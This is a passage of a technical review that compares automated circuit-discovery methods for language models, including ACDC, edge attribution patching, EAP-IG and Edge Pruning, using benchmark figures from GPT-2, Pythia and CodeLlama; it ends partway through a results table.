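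Chen and colleagues then used the differences between the two tests to sort the edges of the IOI circuit. When a component needed only one of its inputs, the inputs nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. When it needed all of them, they came from heads with different functions. At equal size, circuits from the combined test matched the full model about as well as ordinary ACDC circuits did. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes the backups. On real tasks, too, the order of the search affects which of the interchangeable edges ACDC keeps.

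### Circuits that ACDC recovered

For Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they cover all five types of component in it. The circuit includes a path from the first MLP layer through attention heads in the middle of the model to the last MLP layers, which raise the scores of later years. Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in the manual circuit, so ACDC found about a quarter of them.

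The IOI test used 50 prompts from a single template. With τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit with nine attention heads. All nine are among the 26 that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified manually, but they come from only three of the seven classes, and the negative name movers were missing. Lowering τ to 0.00398 produced a circuit of 443 edges that included the negative name movers, along with heads that aren't in the manual circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. ACDC may have included these extra heads by mistake, or the manual work may have missed them, and the comparison doesn't show which. The manual circuit is also only an approximation of the full model. On the same prompts, its logit difference is 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and its KL divergence from the full model is 0.44.

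The Docstring task allows a fuller comparison.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Manual, all connections between eight heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Manual, the proposed wiring | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

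The 98-edge circuit is better than the 464-edge one on both measures. ACDC's smallest circuit is very similar to the wiring researchers had proposed by hand, and includes the same five main heads. It also includes head 1.0, which those researchers had later added to their own circuit because it improved performance. They didn't know where the head was connected, but ACDC found its connections. The smallest circuit leaves out head 1.2, which plays a supporting part and appears only in the larger circuits.

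The last column shows a negative logit difference for both the 34-edge circuit from ACDC and the 37-edge circuit found by hand, which means that on average each gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. ACDC had to keep at least 98 edges for the correct name to score highest. So agreement with a manual circuit is good evidence that ACDC finds what a careful researcher would find, but weaker evidence that the circuit performs the task.

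### Scoring a method across thresholds

The result of a single run depends on τ, so Conmy and colleagues also compared methods over a range of settings. They treated the manual circuit as correct and computed two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of the manual circuit's edges that the method finds. The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it includes. For the Greater-Than circuit with 68 edges, the true-positive rate is 26 per cent and the false-positive rate is 0.

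Lowering τ keeps more edges and usually raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for many values of τ gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. An AUC of 1 means that some setting finds every correct edge and no incorrect ones, and choosing edges at random would give about 0.5. ACDC can score well below 0.5 because it produces a separate circuit for each τ instead of one ranking of edges, and Conmy and colleagues connect the resulting points with steps that assume the worst case between them.

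With KL divergence as the measure and resample ablation, ACDC came out ahead on all three language tasks:

| Task | ACDC | Head importance | Subnetwork Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |

Scoring edges puts the two methods that select components at a disadvantage, which could explain part of ACDC's lead. But ACDC also leads when only components are scored. On IOI it then gets 0.880, compared with 0.842 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.668 for head importance. Its margin over Subnetwork Probing is small throughout. A later section compares ACDC with masks trained on edges.

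A method can have an AUC close to 1 and still find a circuit made up mostly of wrong edges, because circuits are such a small part of the graph. The manual IOI circuit has 1,041 of GPT-2 Small's 32,923 edges. A method that found all 1,041 with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would also include 1,594 wrong edges.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in 16 small transformers whose circuits are known by construction. The networks learned to carry out the steps of a given program, but their weights are more like those of ordinary trained models than a compiler would produce. Over all thresholds, ACDC had the highest median AUC of the eight methods and variants compared, at 0.979. When its circuits could have no more edges than the true ones, a median of 71 per cent of the edges it chose were right, and it found 56 per cent of the true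 circuit. ACDC loses first place if the curve is instead drawn by scoring every method at the same ten circuit sizes.

Conmy and colleagues also compared methods without a reference circuit, by plotting KL divergence against the number of edges kept. They did this for induction in a two-layer model, using 40 passages of 300 tokens. Above about 20 edges, ACDC reached a slightly lower divergence than the other methods for the same number of edges. One of ACDC's circuits contained the two induction heads and the previous-token head that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had identified in this model.

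They then repeated the search on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, which can't perform the task. A method that still finds a good "circuit" there is fitting its answer to the target, and may do the same on a real model. Head importance and Subnetwork Probing both made some progress on the shuffled model with zero ablation, and Subnetwork Probing also made some, though less, with resampling. ACDC was less prone to fitting its answer to the target.

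### The choice of loss and ablation

ACDC's lead depends on the quantity it is set to preserve and on what replaces a removed signal, and its AUC on the same tasks varies widely with both. The task measure is squared error for the Tracr models and the usual metric for each language task, such as the logit difference for IOI.

| Task | KL, resample | Task measure, resample | KL, zero | Task measure, zero |
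|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Tracr, proportion | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reverse | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

ACDC's best-known result, the 68-edge circuit for Greater-Than, came from a run that used the task measure and resampling. ACDC's AUC in that setting is only 0.461, so most other thresholds must have done much worse. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no manually found circuit to help identify the good threshold. On IOI with the task measure, head importance has a higher AUC than ACDC, 0.836 compared with 0.589.

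Task measures such as the logit difference are a problem because they can lead ACDC to a circuit that does the task much better than the model it is supposed to describe. With the logit difference, ACDC removes an edge if doing so lowers the difference by less than τ. Removing an edge that favors the wrong answer raises the difference, so ACDC removes such edges at any threshold. This is why no IOI run on the logit difference found the negative name movers. Some small IOI circuits reached a logit difference above 15, while the full model's is about 4.

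KL divergence penalises changes in either direction, but not equally, even when the logit difference shifts by the same amount. For example, a model that chooses between two names with a logit difference of 4 gives the right name a probability of 98.2 per cent. Removing a head that had lowered the difference by 2 raises the probability to 99.8 per cent, a KL divergence of 0.020. Removing a head that had raised the difference by 2 lowers the probability to 88.1 per cent, a KL divergence of 0.073. At a threshold of 0.0575, as in the nine-head IOI circuit, ACDC would discard the harmful head and keep the helpful one. At a threshold of 0.00398, it would keep both. This fits Conmy and colleagues' finding that the negative heads on IOI appeared only at very small thresholds, along with many other heads.

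They considered two fixes that still use the logit difference as the measure. The first tries to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising the circuit's. This was unstable, because whenever the circuit's score is above the model's, removing a helpful edge brings it closer to the target. In one run of an early version, the score varied between 1.5 and 5.0. The second fix keeps any edge whose removal changes the score by more than τ in either direction. This should keep harmful heads in the circuit, but its AUC on IOI was even lower than the plain logit difference's. The released software has an option to threshold on the absolute change. The Docstring experiments in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) use that software with the option off and KL divergence as the measure.

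Docstring is the only language task where KL divergence has no clear advantage over logit difference. Using logit difference produced the useful circuit with 98 edges, and it scored almost as well as KL divergence across thresholds.

The effect of the ablation is harder to predict. On IOI, zero ablation removes most of the advantage in ACDC's score, probably because ACDC then keeps many edges that carry no task-specific information. On Docstring, repeating the 98-edge run with zero ablation gave a larger and worse circuit, with 177 edges, a KL divergence of 3.35 and a logit difference of −2.9.

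On the Tracr models, by contrast, zeros work better than resampling. With zeros, ACDC recovers both compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold, even when the nodes are single neurons. Plain resampling misses some components because they depend only on an item's position in the list, which doesn't change when the items do. Conmy and colleagues therefore had to randomise the position information in the corrupted run as well, and the scores with resampling were still poor. On induction, too, all the methods generally reached a lower divergence with zeros. ACDC's perfect record on the models with known circuits comes from the ablation that does worst on IOI, so it is weak evidence of how well ACDC would do with the usual one.

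### The cost of testing every edge

ACDC runs the model on the whole set of prompts for each edge it tests, plus once at the start to store the corrupted signals. The compute it needs therefore grows linearly with the number of edges, as *SafeSeek* (2026) also states.

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, because each component can feed into every later one. Pythia-410M has 408 heads and MLP layers in total, 2.6 times as many as Pythia-160M, and seven times as many edges. A model with more parameters can have fewer edges. Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M and only an eighth of the edges, so ACDC needs far fewer tests, although each test takes more computation.

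A high threshold τ also makes ACDC faster, because it cuts off many nodes early and ACDC doesn't have to test their inputs. The nine-head IOI circuit took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU. That run treated each head as having one input instead of separate query, key and value inputs, which cuts the number of edges to about a third. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their work on the five Pythia models, and say this limited how many thresholds and repetitions they could try.

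Adding more machines speeds up ACDC only up to a point. The machines can split the prompts between them, but they must test the edges one at a time, because each test starts from the circuit left by earlier decisions. Tan and colleagues contrast this with methods that score all edges on the intact model and can do much of the work in parallel.

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up each test, without changing the number of tests, by storing most of the numbers in the attention heads in 8 bits instead of 32. Using 8 bits everywhere ruins the search. The smallest step in the 8-bit format is about 0.016, which is too coarse to represent changes as small as the thresholds ACDC often uses, and a small signal disappears when the model adds it to a much larger one in the residual stream. PAHQ therefore keeps full precision for the head whose outgoing edge is being tested. Because ACDC's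 order of tests is known beforehand, the software can load the next head's full-precision weights while the current test is running. On GPT-2, this cut running time by up to 80 per cent and memory use by up to 30 per cent.

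## Can gradients replace the test of each edge?

ACDC spends most of its time testing edges that it then removes. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses a gradient to estimate what removing a signal would do. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses this estimate to score every edge in a model at once, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

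### One gradient for all edges

Let xᵢ be the sum of earlier outputs that component *i* reads. Removing the edge j→i changes this sum by exactly ỹⱼ − yⱼ, the corrupted output of component *j* minus its clean output. Let F be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. A first-order Taylor expansion treats F as a straight line around its value on the clean prompt, which gives

change in F ≈ (ỹⱼ − yⱼ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

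The right-hand side is the edge's attribution score. It multiplies the change in each coordinate of the signal by the rate at which F changes with that coordinate, and adds up the products.

The first factor depends only on the component that sends the signal. The second depends only on the component that receives it, because the derivative with respect to any term in a sum equals the derivative with respect to the sum. One forward pass on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt provide all the y and ỹ values, and one backward pass provides the gradient at every xᵢ. Scoring each edge then takes one dot product, whereas ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests.

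In the three-node graph from the first section, B's signal falls from 2 to 0 and A's from 6 to 0. The output O adds its inputs, so the gradient at each of them is 1. A triples its input, so the gradient there is 3.

| Edge | Change in signal | Gradient at the receiver | Score | True change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→O | −6 | 1 | −6 | −6 |
| B→O | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| B→A | −2 | 3 | −6 | −6 |

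The scores are exact here because the graph is linear. They split up the head importance score that Conmy and colleagues adapted from Michel and colleagues. On a single prompt pair, a head's importance is the absolute value of the sum of the scores of all the edges that leave it. Unlike a list of heads, EAP keeps the destinations of those edges separate.

Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k as the circuit. Taking the absolute value keeps edges that work against the right answer. ACDC discards these edges when it uses the logit difference.

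### Rough estimates, useful rankings

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the manual circuits as the reference. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks and the highest average. ACDC with KL divergence had the highest AUC on the third task.

This result has not held up in every repetition. Wang, Yang and colleagues ran both methods with the task measures to test PAHQ, their faster version of ACDC. EAP had a slightly higher AUC than ACDC on Greater-Than (0.89 against 0.87) but a much lower one on IOI (0.70 against 0.97) and Docstring (0.83 against 0.94). Their AUCs for ACDC are much higher than those Conmy and colleagues reported with the same kind of measure, even though the thresholds cover the same range. Which method has the higher AUC evidently depends on details of the set-up.

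EAP's estimates for individual edges are poor. On Docstring, where the model is small enough to test every edge separately, Syed and colleagues plotted the estimated effects against the true ones and found an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. They concluded that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope alone doesn't show this, because scatter is enough to explain it. In a simple regression, the slope equals the correlation (here √0.27, or about 0.52) times the ratio between the spreads of the two variables, so the true and estimated effects have nearly the same spread.

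Some of the largest errors have a clear cause. For several outlying edges, Syed and colleagues recorded the logit difference as they gradually moved the signal from its clean to its corrupted value. The curve bent downwards, so a straight line drawn from the clean end overshot. The edges with this problem started at the embeddings, and Syed and colleagues suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

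Estimates with errors of this size can still give the right circuit, because the circuit depends only on which edges reach the top k. Suppose five edges have true effects of 4, 3, 2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the estimates are 9, 3, 5, 0.02 and 0.2. The first estimate is more than double the true value and the order has changed, but the top three edges are the same. In real circuits, too, most edges have almost no effect. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

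However, a ranking that is mostly right can still miss an edge that the rest of the circuit depends on. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) tested whether EAP's circuits could do the task. It measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance on clean prompts and 0 is its performance on corrupted ones. The smallest EAP circuit for IOI that included at least 90 per cent of the manual circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 0.51.

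### Flat gradients

A gradient describes only what happens close to the clean value. If a unit is saturated there, meaning that small changes in its input make no difference, every edge into it scores zero. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input a, capped at 1, and a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Changing a from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the output is flat at a = 2, so the gradient is 0 and EAP misses the edge.

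The OR gate from the previous section, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), also has zero gradient at a = b = 1, because the expression inside the ReLU is −1. Both inputs therefore score zero and EAP drops both, while ACDC keeps one. These scores correctly estimate the effect of removing either input alone, which is zero. Any test of single edges on the intact model has the same weakness.

Hanna and colleagues address both cases with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on explaining neural networks. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. For the OR gate, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with a = b = t, and the output along it is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2t). The gradient with respect to each input is 1 until t reaches ½ and 0 after that. The average is 0.5, so each input gets credit for half of the output. The scores in the table below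 are negative because they estimate the effect of removing an input.

| Unit | True change when one input is removed | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output capped at 1, a = 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| OR gate, a = b = 1 | 0 for either input | 0 for each | −0.5 for each |
| AND gate, a = b = 1 | −1 for either input | −1 for each | −0.5 for each |

EAP-IG corrects the estimate for the capped unit. For the OR and AND gates, its estimate of what removing one edge does is less accurate but more useful for finding a circuit, because it finds both inputs of each gate. It gives the two gates the same scores, so it can't tell them apart.

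In a real model, the path runs through the token embeddings. With z for the embeddings of the clean prompt and z̃ for those of the corrupted prompt, EAP-IG runs the model on m blends of the two and scores each edge as

(ỹⱼ − yⱼ) · (1/m) × the sum over k = 1 to m of ∂F/∂xᵢ at z̃ + (k/m)(z − z̃)

With m = 1, the only blend is the clean prompt and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. Five steps give only a rough average. For the OR gate, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each input would get 0.4 instead of 0.5. But three steps worked about as well as fifty on the three tasks where they varied the number of steps. A simpler method averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts. It would give each input of the OR gate 0.5, and it did worse than EAP-IG on only one of six tasks.

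EAP-IG can also use KL divergence. The full model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient on the clean prompt is zero for every edge and EAP cannot rank the edges. On a blended prompt, the output differs from the clean one and the gradient is no longer zero.

### Circuits that work

Hanna and colleagues compared the faithfulness of circuits from EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small.

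| Task | Example | EAP-IG compared with EAP |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… Mary gave a drink to" → "John" | no better; both level off at about 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | about the same; both pass 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" → above 17 | about 0.1 higher for small circuits |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | at least 0.2 higher at every size |
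| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | far higher; EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category names | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | far higher, and the gap widens with size |

Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from the true effect of removing each edge on its own, which took much longer. On IOI, these circuits soon passed 0.8 faithfulness, so using gradient estimates did reduce faithfulness there. On the task with category names, though, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges, while the circuits based on true effects did not. They advise caution about this result, since omitting heads that hurt performance can also raise a circuit's score.

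EAP-IG's advantage over EAP comes from the top 50 or so edges, where it did better. Its estimates were not more accurate overall, since its errors were not consistently smaller and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the true one. For subject-verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, although the circuit needs it, while EAP-IG ranked it highly. This is consistent with the gates, where EAP-IG is useful because it gives credit to edges that a single removal would miss.

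How one assembles the circuit also matters, because the k highest-scoring edges may include some that have no effect, since they lead to a component with no path to the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore start from the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. This gives every edge a path to the output, but a component may still lack inputs. For subject-verb agreement, so many heads in EAP's circuits lacked inputs that removing the useless parts left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

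### Why the benchmarks disagree

On *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores circuits over a range of sizes, gradient methods and trained masks did best, and EAP-IG had the best average score. Newer methods change how the gradient is computed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a variant called RelP, which treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass and passes the signal straight through some nonlinear steps. On Llama 3.1, RelP came closest to the full model's behaviour on three of the benchmark's tasks and second closest on the other two.

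Bayat Makou and colleagues got a very different result when they gave EAP-IG the same number of edges as ACDC. They counted how often a circuit's most likely next token was correct on the copying task from the previous section.

| Pythia model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same number of edges | EAP-IG, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42% | 24% | 36% (1.5 times the edges) |
| 160M | 92% | 15% | 49% (2 times) |
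| 410M | 96% | 9% | 58% (3 times) |
| 1B | 93% | 6% | 58% (3 times) |
| 1.4B | 88% | 2% | 60% (5 times) |

For the four larger models, they report that EAP-IG's circuits keep 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's keep 79 to 99 per cent. The last column shows the smallest circuit they tested that reached half of the full model's accuracy. They call these larger circuits comparable to ACDC's in faithfulness, but their accuracy is still far lower.

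The size of the circuits probably explains much of the disagreement. MIB tests ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and measures the area under or around the resulting curve. Circuits with less than 10 per cent of the edges account for only about a tenth of that area, while those with more than 50 per cent account for half. ACDC's circuits for the four larger Pythia models have between 3 and 12 per cent of the edges, so a method could do badly at those sizes and still score well on MIB. Bayat Makou and colleagues also let ACDC choose the sizes, which may favour it.

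The two tests also define success differently. MIB uses the logit difference between the right answer and one alternative, so a circuit can score well even if it ranks some third token above both. In the copying test, the right token must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. The task may also matter, because copying needs previous-token heads to pass information to induction heads, and a circuit missing one of these links can fail entirely.

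Finally, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the top-scoring edges without checking that they were connected, and name disconnected edges as a reason for preferring ACDC. Hanna and colleagues' method of assembling a circuit would avoid some of these failures. The copying test used ten interpolation steps, so too few steps is an unlikely cause. The result is strong evidence against taking the top k edges from EAP-IG to find a small circuit, but it doesn't show how much of the problem lies in the scores and how much in the way they were used.

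### Shortening the slower search

Researchers can also use gradients to choose which edges to test. Syed and colleagues ran EAP first and then ran ACDC on the remaining edges. On Docstring, the combination matched the manual circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend it for future work. If EAP keeps 2,000 of the 32,923 edges in GPT-2 Small, ACDC has 94 per cent fewer edges to test. But EAP would remove both inputs of an OR gate before ACDC started, so the first step has to keep plenty of edges or use integrated gradients.

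Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used the time saved to look at smaller parts of a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Mamba is a recurrent alternative to the transformer. They first treated each layer as one unit and used EAP with integrated gradients to find the fewest edges that gave 85 per cent accuracy on IOI. They then split the layers into their internal parts and ran ACDC on the smaller graph. The final circuit had 88 per cent accuracy on new prompts. Accuracy rose because they set ACDC's threshold so low that it mostly removed edges that hurt performance.

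PAHQ takes the opposite approach, keeping all of ACDC's tests but reducing the compute each one needs. Its AUC was slightly lower than ordinary ACDC's on IOI (0.96 compared with 0.98) and dropped more on Docstring (0.89 compared with 0.95). It would help EAP much less, because EAP scores many edges together and PAHQ would have to keep all the heads involved at full precision. Wang, Yang and colleagues don't think the problem is solved for the largest models.

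*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines EAP with Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, which trains a mask for every edge. In the combined method, HAP, EAP first prunes the edges loosely, and its scores set the starting values of the masks. The paper compares HAP, EAP and Edge Pruning on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with about 94 per cent of the edges removed.

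| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

HAP took 46 per cent less time than Edge Pruning, with slightly lower accuracy and almost the same KL divergence. It also kept all four S-inhibition heads, which turn the name movers away from the repeated name. EAP lost some of them at this sparsity, perhaps because the scores of their edges are centred around zero, as Syed and colleagues found. Edges from the name movers, which write the answer directly, had clearly negative scores. A loose first cut keeps edges with scores near zero until they can be tested together with the others during training. Gu and colleagues tried only one task and one model, and had not yet tuned how much EAP should remove.

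A similar combination did well on more tasks in a 2025 competition based on MIB. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores, then combined the result with the scores of three methods from the EAP family. This gave the best overall result on the leaderboard. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were among the most effective strategies.

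## How can all edges be pruned together by training masks?

ACDC tests each edge on the part of the model that remains after earlier removals, while attribution patching scores each edge on the intact model. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives every edge a mask and trains all the masks together, as Subnetwork Probing does for components. The model's weights stay frozen, so training can only change which signals get through.

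### Blending clean and corrupted signals

Each edge j→i has a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. In the notation of the first section, component *i* computes

yᵢ = fᵢ(sum over all earlier j of [zⱼᵢ × yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) × ỹⱼ])

This is the full model when every mask is 1. A mask of 0 removes the edge by resample ablation, and a value in between blends the clean and corrupted signals. In the three-node graph, B sends the output O a signal of 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. With a mask of 0.25 on that edge, O receives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5.

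The corrupted values ỹⱼ come from a stored run of the full model. The values yⱼ come from the masked model, so a change to one mask affects everything downstream, and the gradient for each mask depends on the current state of all the others.

Bhaskar and colleagues call the stored list of all earlier outputs a disentangled residual stream. They compute a separate blend of these outputs for each component that reads from it. Like Conmy and colleagues, they give each attention head separate incoming edges for its queries, keys and values.

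### Drawing the masks at random

If the masks were plain numbers, many might settle at values such as 0.4, which correspond to no circuit at all. Edge Pruning therefore draws each mask at random, as Subnetwork Probing does, from a hard concrete distribution. Louizos, Welling and Kingma had developed this tool for pruning neural networks. Training adjusts one number per edge, log α. At each step, the software draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

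s = σ(⅔ × log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)

z = 1.2 × s − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

where σ is the same function as in Subnetwork Probing. For u = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so only log α matters:

| log α | s | 1.2 × s − 0.1 | Mask z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| −3 | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 |

Over all draws of u, a log α of −3 gives a mask of exactly 0 about 71 per cent of the time, and a log α of 2 gives exactly 1 about 35 per cent of the time. The further log α moves from zero, the less the draw matters. (Cao and colleagues divide their trained parameter by β as well, which puts it on a different scale but allows the same masks.)

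### Steering the sparsity

With nothing to discourage open masks, training would leave them all at 1, where the KL divergence from the full model is zero. Edge Pruning therefore minimises

KL divergence + λ₁ × gap + λ₂ × gap²

where the gap is the target sparsity minus the current sparsity. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower this total, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. As long as the sparsity lags behind its target, the gap is positive and both multipliers grow, so the pressure to close edges builds up. If the sparsity overshoots, the gap becomes negative and λ₁ falls again. Bhaskar and colleagues include the λ₁ term because it lets the sparsity overshoot, which stops it from trailing the target by a constant amount.

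The target sparsity rises linearly from 0 to its final value. In the GPT-2 experiments, this takes the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. The sparsity usually ends slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues often set the target above 1. No circuit can reach such a target, but it pushes the masks towards higher sparsity.

Edge masks alone had trouble getting there. Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node, and the effective mask on an edge is

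mask of the edge × mask of the node that sends the signal

Closing one node mask removes all the edges that leave the node, so training can discard a useless component in one go. A node mask can't bring back an edge whose own mask is closed.

At the end, the software rounds every mask to 0 or 1. The share of edges it keeps equals the average of all the masks, and it searches for the threshold that gives this share. If ten masks are 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and five zeros, their average is 0.3, so three edges stay and the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. This step doesn't ensure that the remaining edges connect. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), which trains edge masks to a sparsity of 98 per cent, notes that its rounding doesn't force a path from the start of the residual stream to the end.

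### What joint training can catch

The gate from earlier outputs 1 if a is 1 or if b and c are both 1. When all three inputs are 1, ACDC may keep b and c instead of a alone. Scores computed on the intact model don't help, because removing any single input leaves the output at 1.

As a simplification, suppose each mask draw is either on or off, and every input starts with a probability of 0.9 of being on. The output depends on a whenever b and c are not both on, which has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. It depends on b only when a is off and c is on, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the same goes for c. These probabilities are also the rates at which the expected error falls as each input becomes more likely to be on. If the sparsity penalty is 0.15 per input, raising a's probability reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, while raising b's or c's does not. Training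 therefore raises a's probability and lowers the other two, which makes the output depend on a even more often, until only a remains. This is the smallest circuit, and training finds it regardless of the order in which the inputs are listed.

However, suppose training begins with edge a nearly always off and edges b and c nearly always on. Then b and c nearly always determine the output and a rarely does, so training keeps the larger circuit. Because gradient descent can get stuck this way, Edge Pruning may do better than a greedy search but isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

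Edge Pruning also needs a lot of memory, since it stores every component's output on both prompts. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports that Edge Pruning takes roughly five times as much GPU memory as its own node masks, and close to 50 minutes per run instead of under 6. Edge Pruning also has many settings to choose. For GPT-2, Bhaskar and colleagues picked the targets for the node masks from a few pilot runs. On the Tracr program that reverses a list, it was easy to make the penalty too weak or too strong until they increased the number of steps to 6,000.

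### Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

Earlier studies had usually tested a circuit on the prompts used to find it. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate test prompts, including 36,084 for a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. They compared the three methods in GPT-2 Small at a sparsity of 96.6 per cent, running each on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Method | KL and time, 200 examples | KL and time, 400 examples | KL and time, 100,000 examples |
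|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 18,783 s | 0.88 in 40,759 s | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 in 21 s | 3.66 in 43 s | 3.78 in 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 2,756 s | 0.22 in 2,931 s | 0.20 in 3,042 s |

If the full model is nearly certain of the right name, a circuit that picks between the two names at random has a KL divergence of about 0.69. On this version of IOI, the circuits from ACDC and EAP are therefore worse than random guessing, and only Edge Pruning's circuit is much use for understanding how the model chooses. Using more examples did not improve EAP's results.

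Edge Pruning's running time barely changes with the size of the dataset because its number of steps is fixed. With 3,000 steps of 32 examples, it processes 96,000 examples per run, so it uses each example 480 times if the dataset has 200 examples, and most examples once if it has 100,000. At the rate in the table, ACDC would have needed nearly four months for 100,000 examples.

Edge Pruning's advantage depends on the task. On gendered pronouns and a single-template version of IOI, it was about as faithful as the other methods at low sparsities and slightly more faithful at high ones. On Greater-Than and the 30-template IOI, it was considerably more faithful, especially with few edges. Its IOI circuit at 98.8 per cent sparsity had the same KL divergence and performance as ACDC's at 96.8 per cent, which had 2.65 times as many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that testing edges one at a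 time, or estimating their effects from one gradient, works well enough when the prompts are all alike or there are only two plausible answers.

The comparison did not include EAP-IG, which came out at about the same time and, as the previous section described, finds much better circuits than EAP on several tasks. It therefore shows that Edge Pruning improved on the methods of early 2024, but not that training masks beats every other use of gradients.

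Edge Pruning also recovered both Tracr circuits exactly, using zero ablation. ACDC had already done this, so the result shows only that Edge Pruning passes an easy test.

### A model with 13 billion parameters

The main advantage of training all the masks together is that the number of runs need not grow with the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues used this method to study CodeLlama-13B, a Meta programming model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Its graph has 3,872,820 edges, and ACDC would have to test millions of them one by one.

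Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether the model solves a task the same way from an instruction as from worked examples. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". In one setting, the prompt included an instruction to evaluate the expression as True or False. In the other, the few-shot setting, it included three solved expressions and no instruction. They generated 3,840 expressions for training and 3,070 for testing, each with three to six truth values, and trained a separate set of masks for each setting.

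| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Same answer as full model, instruction | Same answer as full model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
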